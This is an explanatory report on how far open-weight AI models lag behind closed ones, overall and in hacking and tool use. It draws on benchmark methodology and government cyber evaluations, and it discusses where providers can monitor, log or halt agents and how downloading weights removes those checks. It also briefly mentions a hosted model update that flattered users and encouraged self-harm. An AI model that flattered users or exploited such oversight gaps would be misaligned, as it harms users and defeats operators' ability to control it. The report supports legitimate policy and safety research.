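# How long leading AI developers stay ahead of open-weight models, and what that means for restricting sensitive uses of tools

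## Open-weight models, hosted models and tool use

Large language models write text, including computer code, by predicting it one small piece at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish many of their models as files that anyone can download. These open-weight models trail the best hosted models by some months, and both kinds can now run programs, search the web and edit files. Dangerous uses, such as breaking into computers, are harder to restrict with open-weight models because a company can refuse someone access to a hosted model but can't control what people do with a downloaded copy.

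### Weights, and what "open" means

The file holds the model's weights, which are numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the next piece of text well, and afterwards they stay fixed. To make a prediction, the program turns the text so far into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. Practically everything the model can do is stored in the weights.

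To run a model, a person needs its weights, a standard program for serving them and enough hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, needs a lot of hardware because its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. But Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* noted that anyone with the machines can run it without contacting Moonshot.

A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a partner's. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Some arrangements fall in between. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions developers who give some users limited access to the weights. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats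 this irreversibility as a defining feature of the risk. Z.ai, which publishes weights itself, co-wrote the framework.

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, released a definition for AI on 28 October 2024. To meet it, a developer must publish the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and whatever training data it can legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested existing models against the definition passed Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) pointed out that a model could qualify without fully open data,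 and called this a gap that someone would have to fill. The Initiative argues that requiring fully open data could rule out open-source AI in fields such as medicine, since nobody may republish patient records. Few developers come near the standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required description of its data.

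Whether a developer releases training data and code along with the weights makes little difference to controlling misuse. The data and code help researchers study or reproduce a model, but someone who only wants to use it, or to retrain it until it stops refusing, can do so with the weights alone.

### What licences add

Downloadable models come with a licence. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both written for ordinary software, let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice attached. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build OLMo, lists DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0.

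Other developers write their own terms, and Moonshot's have grown stricter (Willison, 2026). For Kimi K2, in July 2025, Moonshot added a paragraph to the MIT licence requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. For Kimi K3, it also required companies that sell access to language models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if their group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only of companies with revenue above $10 billion. Meta's Llama and Google's early Gemma models come with lists of forbidden uses.

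These licence terms do little to prevent hacking. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page limits what users do with the model only by requiring them to comply with the law, and it exempts purely internal use from the revenue and display rules. Lists of forbidden uses are stricter, but Lambert cautions that courts have not tested many of these terms, and a contract mainly deters people whom the developer can find and sue. The revenue rules do constrain cloud companies somewhat. Almost every platform that resells models is already over Moonshot's threshold, according to Interconnected, so Moonshot has a say in which large companies host Kimi K3 for others.

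### A tool call, step by step

A language model on its own can only output text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which introduced the company's first tools, notes that this text can contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out. In tool use, the model outputs a request for an outside action, then continues working with the result. The harness is the software that offers the tools, runs the calls and returns the results. An agent is a model in a harness that takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in enough detail to follow a job through it.

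Suppose a programmer maintains a small library of date functions, and an automated test fails because one function rejects 29 February 2028. She types an instruction to fix the function.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing her instruction, standing instructions, the current folder, the rules on permissions and a list of tools. Each tool is listed with a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The basic tool in Codex, named "shell", accepts a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. With that tool, the model can do most of what a person can do by typing commands. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes settings that let an application limit the model to some of the listed tools or to none.

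The model then replies with either a message for the programmer, which ends the job, or a structured request. Here it writes a request for the shell tool, with the command that runs the tests as its input. At this point the model has only produced text, and the command has not run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own".

The harness checks the request against the permission rules, asks the programmer for approval if they require it, and runs the command. The test fails again and prints an error. The harness adds the request and the error to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The model then requests the file that contains the function, an edit to the leap-year rule, and a second run of the tests, each in a separate pass through the loop. When the tests pass, the model writes an ordinary message saying what it changed, and the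 loop stops. A real repair may be less direct, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back.

### Who can see, refuse or stop each step

The programmer could give the same job to a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers, or to a model she has downloaded. The loop is the same in both cases, but different people have power over it.

| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
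|---|---|---|
| The harness sends the task and the tool list | The provider sees both, can log them, and can reject the request or close the account | Only the user, or whoever runs the machine, sees or logs them |
| The model writes a request | The model may refuse because of its training; the provider's filters can also block the output | The model may refuse because of its training, until someone retrains it; the user can switch off any filter |
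| The harness runs the command | The user's harness can block or stop it; the provider can do so only for tools on its own servers | The user's harness can block or stop it |
| The result returns to the model | The provider sees and can log whatever the harness sends | Only the user sees or logs it |
| The loop repeats | The provider can stop answering, tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model | The user decides when to stop; the developer cannot recall the copy |

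How much a provider sees depends partly on its contracts. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts, responses and the results of its automated classifiers. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, so in the date example the logs could hold her commands, the contents of her files and every error message. Some approved customers have an agreement under which OpenAI keeps none of this. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately, although some serious misuse is visible only across many. It proposed automated checks across related interactions that would report the type of suspected problem to its staff without showing them the text.

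The provider can see the conversation, but it has less control over what the tools do. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, but the customer's application runs the vast majority of tool calls. In those cases the provider can decline to write the next request, but it can't interrupt a command that the customer's machine has already started, and it relies on the harness to report accurately what the command did.

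Even that is lost when the model is downloaded. Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 gives the commands for serving the model on one's own machine, using a request format compatible with OpenAI's. Codex lets the user choose the address to which it sends requests. Moving an agent from a hosted model to a local one can therefore take little more than a change in a settings file, provided that the local server accepts the format the harness uses.

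*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies the publication of a model's weights as the critical boundary. A developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down only before the weights are published. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recall that OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, then restored the old version after learning from outside testers that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

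An open-weight model can also run on somebody else's servers. Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot's own platform for its first days, and cloud companies now offer many open-weight models. These hosts can log, filter and refuse requests much as OpenAI can, but a customer they refuse can try another host or download the weights. The operators of the services that an agent contacts have controls that don't depend on which model the agent uses. If the programmer's agent tries to upload the repaired code to a code-hosting site, the site can log or reject the upload.

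### How tool use spread

- **March 2023.** OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins, with partners such as Expedia and Slack. It ran two tools itself: a browser that could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and a code interpreter with no internet access.
- **June 2023.** OpenAI added function calling, with which developers could describe functions of their own to a model. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI*, a note written on the day, explained that the model returns a description of the call and the developer's code executes it.
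- **November 2024.** Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A tool built to it can work with many harnesses, and Codex now accepts such tools.
- **July 2025.** Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, which it had trained to use tools.

Control gradually moved from developers to customers. In early 2023, OpenAI controlled the model, the interpreter and the interpreter's firewall. With function calling, tools ran on customers' machines, and with open-weight models like Kimi K2, the model could run there too.

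### Sensitive and dual-use capabilities

A use is sensitive when its misuse could do serious harm, which gives a developer or government reason to limit access. Most sensitive uses are dual use, meaning the same skill serves legitimate and harmful ends. An agent looking for security flaws reads code, forms a guess, runs something to check it and reads the result, as the agent with the failing test did. Whether this is defence or attack depends on who owns the program and what happens to the finding, and the tool calls may not reveal either.

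In August 2026, Z.ai judged its new GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Published security fixes also show attackers where the flaws are. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3 could turn public fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users.

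Biological knowledge can also be used for good or harm. Knowing how a virus enters human cells helps vaccine designers and could help someone who wants to make a weapon. But causing harm with that knowledge still requires laboratory work, whereas an agent with a shell and a network connection can carry out much of a cyberattack on its own. The two fields may also differ in how well developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which removing texts from the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, though another attempt failed. They leave open whether the method could work for hacking, where offensive and defensive skills overlap so much.

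*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones overall, and in October that they were six to seven months behind in hacking. Anyone who imposes or relies on such a restriction needs to know whether it will hold while the model stays closed, and how long it will be before anyone can download a model with the same capability.

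## Measuring the overall distance between open and closed models

Researchers produce estimates like Epoch AI's four months by taking the best available open-weight model and measuring how much earlier a closed model first did equally well. Deciding what "equally well" means is the hard part, and estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months.

### Lag and score gap

The comparison needs a single scale on which every model has a score. For each date, the researcher notes the best score that any publicly available closed model has reached so far, and does the same for open-weight models. On a chart, each record is a staircase that stays level until a better model comes out. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two staircases:

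lag = date the weights became public − first date a closed model reached the same score

The score gap is the vertical distance on a given day:

score gap = best closed score − best open-weight score

Raschka (2026) did this calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026, using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of language models. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days at release and 93 days by 3 December. The best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points higher.

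The lag grew by 29 days although neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Fable 5.1 had changed. Until an open-weight model scores above 337, the best one available is only as good as a closed model from 1 September, so the lag grows by one day every day. It drops only when a better open-weight model comes out, so a model's lag is lowest on the day of its release. If a record-setting open-weight model came out every three months and was always three months behind on arrival, the lag would rise from three months to six between releases, fall back to three with each new one, and average four and a half.

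The score gap doesn't change between releases, but jumps when a better closed model comes out. If Anthropic had released a model on 4 December that scored 450, the score gap would have grown from 31 points to 113 in a day, while the lag would have grown from 93 days to 94. Because the lag can be short even when the score gap is large, the score gap is needed to measure how much more a closed model can do.

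Both figures also describe the past. The 64 days measure a catch-up that had already finished, but a company that restricts Claude Fable 5.2 wants to know when an open-weight model will reach 368, which nobody knew on 3 December. Averages of finished catch-ups leave out those still under way, some of which may turn out to be the longest. If open-weight developers began to fall behind, the average would therefore show it late.

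### Putting different tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. No single benchmark is enough to measure the overall distance between open and closed models over time. Models improve so quickly that a benchmark that is hard one year is often too easy the next, and few models from 2023 have scores on the benchmarks of 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

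Averaging several benchmarks doesn't solve this if the benchmarks keep changing. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results. Its top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 the following summer, even though the models had improved, because the tests had become harder. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed three older benchmarks in January 2026, added new ones, and revised the selection again in June.

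Item response theory gets around the problem. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Applied to language models, it gives each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope a. The formula that links them is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher and a less capable one lower. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

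Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the same difficulty on the Epoch Capabilities Index (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). Suppose model A was tested only on WeirdML and scored 39%, while model B was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%. The raw scores are not comparable, but the index can place both models on one scale. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML, so A belongs at about 140. A capability of 150 is 4.6 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty. Multiplying that by the slope of 0.21 gives 0.97, which the formula converts to 72%. B therefore belongs at about 150, ten points above A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. On WeirdML, B should score 59%.

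In practice, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. This works because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave the program no release dates, so the method did not assume the steady rise in capability that they found.

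The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that a single score means nothing without others to compare it with. Scores can also shift when new results come in, even for models that nobody has retested. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index, which Raschka used, as an estimate of the same type.

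The method's largest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is not really true and that they chose it for simplicity. In their results, for example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. An overall lag is therefore an average over many skills. A model trained heavily for one skill can be much closer to the frontier in that skill than it is overall, so hacking and tool use need separate tests.

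### What the estimates say

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The headline gave the lag as around three months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one if the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126.

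In May 2026 Epoch AI did a new calculation of the lag for the first five months of that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model available had not been significantly better. To test significance, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI counted it as level. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average rose to six months.

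The average score gap was 8 points in the May calculation, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. That is roughly the gap between Kimi K2.6 (151.6) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), which came out three days apart in April.

The evidence that the gap grew between October and May is weak, although Epoch AI calls the May gap slightly larger. The estimated lag rose from three months to four, but four months is well inside the interval of the October estimate, and the two calculations used different rules. The gap in points rose from 7 to 8, but the scale had changed. In October, Epoch AI illustrated its 7 points with the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which was about 6 points in that fit. After the refit in May, the same two models were less than 3 points apart.

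The choice of benchmarks matters more than any of this. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark, unlike those in a private one, and they can train on similar tasks or fail to remove the questions from their training data. One can measure the lag on each benchmark separately, without a common scale, by counting the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold, such as 40%, to when an open-weight model does. This gives a lag of roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks, with results into spring 2026, and eight to ten months on eight private ones. On both sets the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

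The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, a figure similar to that from the private benchmarks. CAISI also used a form of item response theory, with a scale on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task, for instance by raising the probability from 50% to 75%. But it assessed only one model, and its chart compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open-weight ones.

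| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, generous rule | Average over the days from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, strict rule | The same days, requiring a higher central estimate | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Five named models on the day their weights came out | 64 to 175 days |
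| Public benchmarks, spring 2026 | Time between threshold crossings on nine tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, spring 2026 | Time between threshold crossings on eight tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | About 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread arises because the estimates measure the lag on different days. Raschka's figures are for release day, when the lag is lowest, whereas Epoch AI's May figure averages over every day, including the weeks before a new release, when the lag is highest. Raschka also includes models that were not the best open-weight model of their time. The 175-day figure is for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026 with a score of 323, four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Ergo's lag shows how far behind American open-weight models are, but its release didn't affect the overall lag.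 Of the other four models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, so the range without Ergo is two to four months.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, and Raschka's figure of 71 days counts from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May. Epoch AI rated the same Llama model as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model that summer, because the difference between 128 points and 130 was not significant. By that rule, there was no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Epoch AI's rule is the more cautious one for someone relying on a restriction, because it gives the earliest date on which an open-weight model may have been as good.

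Training towards public tests probably explains most of the remaining difference between four to six months and eight to ten. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its May estimate may be too low, noting that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores.

The private figures also have weaknesses. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty set-up at a host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some of the private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and if that helped its models, closed models reached each threshold earlier than they otherwise would have. Both problems would make the lag look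 longer than it is. Deciding which threshold crossings to count also took some judgement, because many benchmarks have not been run on every important model.

Even so, the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how models compare on unfamiliar work. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to six months on tests that developers can see. The gap in general ability is likely longer, perhaps by several months, though the difference is hard to estimate from eight benchmarks.

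### Other ways to get the lag wrong

**Saturated tests.** A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, and the formula shows why it then stops being useful for comparing them. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, going from a capability of 140 to 150 should raise a score from 25% to 72%, while going from 165 to 175 should raise it only from 98.4% to 99.8%. A few careless errors or faulty questions could hide that second 10-point gap in capability, making an open-weight model at 165 look as if it had caught up with a closed one at 175.

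The same thing happens when a test is so hard that every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since few models have done well enough on them to show where the middle of the curve lies. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains a trade-off that test designers can't easily avoid. Questions of similar difficulty distinguish well between models near that level but badly between all others. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover more models, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

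**Unreleased closed models.** All these estimates count from the day a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI adds that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. The gap between what open and closed developers can build is therefore longer than the measured lag. The release date is the right starting point for measuring how long the public had access to a capability only through a company's service. To measure how much warning the developer had, the count should start when the developer first saw the capability in its own tests, a date outsiders rarely know.

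**Announcements.** Developers often announce a model before anyone can use or download it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI's data lists both dates. Counting from the announcement would add 117 days to the lag of any open-weight model that later matched o3. Dating an open-weight model too early makes the lag too short instead. Overlooking Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 would shorten it by two weeks, which is a large error when the whole lag may be 64 days.

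Missing results and uneven testing can distort the measured gap between open and closed models. In October 2025, Epoch AI did not yet have enough results for gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, two recent open-weight models, and warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. Developers' self-reported scores can skew the gap in either direction, since a company may publish only its best ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running many tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish all results, including unfavorable ones. Test settings also affect scores. In Epoch AI's October data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136 when it answered directly and 139 when it could first write a long chain of reasoning. Those 3 points are almost half of the average gap that Epoch AI reported at the time. If a tester gives one side more room to reason than the other, part of the measured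 gap comes from the settings.

### A trend line that reached zero

In June 2026, the lag between open and closed models seemed about to disappear. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a chart circulating on social media that showed how far open-weight models were behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

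On that day the lag was 93 days by Raschka's calculation, and the score gap was 31 points. Open-weight models had not caught up.

This is not quite a test of the prediction, because Dborin used the Intelligence Index and Raschka the Progress Index. Repeating Dborin's calculation with the December version of the Intelligence Index would not have settled it either, because that version covered a different set of tasks. Artificial Analysis had removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September, and SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam in October. It had also replaced its test of work at a computer's command line with a harder version.

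The straight line was a poor forecast in any case. Extended a few more months, it would have put open-weight models ahead of closed ones. It also falls smoothly, whereas the actual lag drops with each good open-weight release and grows in between. Raschka's release-day figures of 71, 130, 95 and 64 days, from July 2024 to November 2026, don't show a steady decline.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe the trend line either, and repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis had results. The average lag across them stayed almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months. That is close to the four to six months that other methods give for public tests. Coding accounted for much of the apparent progress. On the coding index, open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks the lag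 grew moderately.

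## Measuring the distance for tool use and hacking

A company that restricts hacking with its model needs to know when an open-weight model will be able to hack equally well. The overall lag is an average over many skills, so it predicts that date poorly.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, it was 95 days behind closed models on Raschka's overall measure, but closer in some kinds of tool use and far behind in hacking. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mozilla lists it at 88.3 and OpenAI's closed model Sol at 88.8, although developers ran most of the tests in that comparison themselves. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a score of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for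 the top American models.

The overall lag can also overstate the lag in hacking. CAISI, the US government centre that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability, but similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in hacking. No fixed correction to the overall lag would have given the right hacking lag for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

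### How to test one skill

The alternative is to give open and closed models tasks that need the restricted skill, then compare the release date of the best open-weight model with those of the closed models it matches. The lag is calculated the same way as an overall lag, but because hacking requires tool use, the result depends more on the test setup.

Testers have to choose a harness, and CAISI ran most of its agent tests in the same simple one for every model. They also have to set a budget, usually in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model with a larger budget can try more approaches before it has to stop. Testers also have to deal with safeguards, since a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of skill. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer filters off but their trained refusals in place.

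Task length also affects the measured distance between models. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each of which depends on the one before. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right would finish the attack in 19% of attempts, and a model with a 99% chance would finish in 72%. Two models that look almost equal on short tasks can therefore be far apart on long ones. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, which makes the effect less extreme, but it is still a reason to test both short and long tasks.

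### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both kinds in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

Each short task tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare the results with those of older models. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 need roughly one to three years of experience in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens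 per attempt.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

To test models on long tasks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. The range it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model started with a foothold in the network and made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

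Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

AISI estimated from the tasks and ranges together that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long job. Losing track of the job is a plausible explanation for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent's record of its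 work grows with every tool call, and Mozilla lists V4 Pro at 41% on a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, compared with 89% for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
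| One short task, GLM-5.2 and its match | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task, V4 Pro and its match | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

The task costs cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. All the figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. At these prices, about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs help only where a single run has some chance of success, so they add nothing if every run stalls at the same step.

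The study's ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. This makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company, but it doesn't obviously favour open or closed models. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

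A larger uncertainty was whether open-weight models would keep up. GLM-5.2 matched models released in November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### Score gaps on knowledge, programming and hacking

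CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how much that jump mattered. The table gives some of its scores, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software translation, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
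| CTF-Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 matched the closed models on GPQA, but every model scored above 90%, so the test was saturated. The agent tests were less saturated. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and its score depends on how far it gets towards full control of the program.

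GLM-5.2 was 6 to 14 points behind on SWE-bench Verified but 19 to 38 points behind on PortBench. The two tests involve different work, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the pattern of open-weight models doing worse on private tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software benchmark. Epoch AI saw a similar pattern when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work. The closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even on those (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

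ExploitBench is public, so secrecy can't explain the gap in its scores. GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview, although CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was only four months behind when it came out. These results are compatible because GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, and closed models improved sharply in April.

### Whether open-weight models repeated the jump

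Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and had not caught up either. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, whereas the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

The gap was wider at the hardest stage of ExploitBench, where the model must be able to run arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 managed this for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 on average. Results at this stage are a better guide to the restricted skill than the overall score, which also credits early steps such as crashing the program. Small differences in the overall score also mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test and 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same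 month.

GLM-5.3 was much closer. Epoch AI measures hacking with a version of its Capabilities Index built from about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct attacks. It uses the same kind of statistical model as the overall index. Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. The best closed models in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

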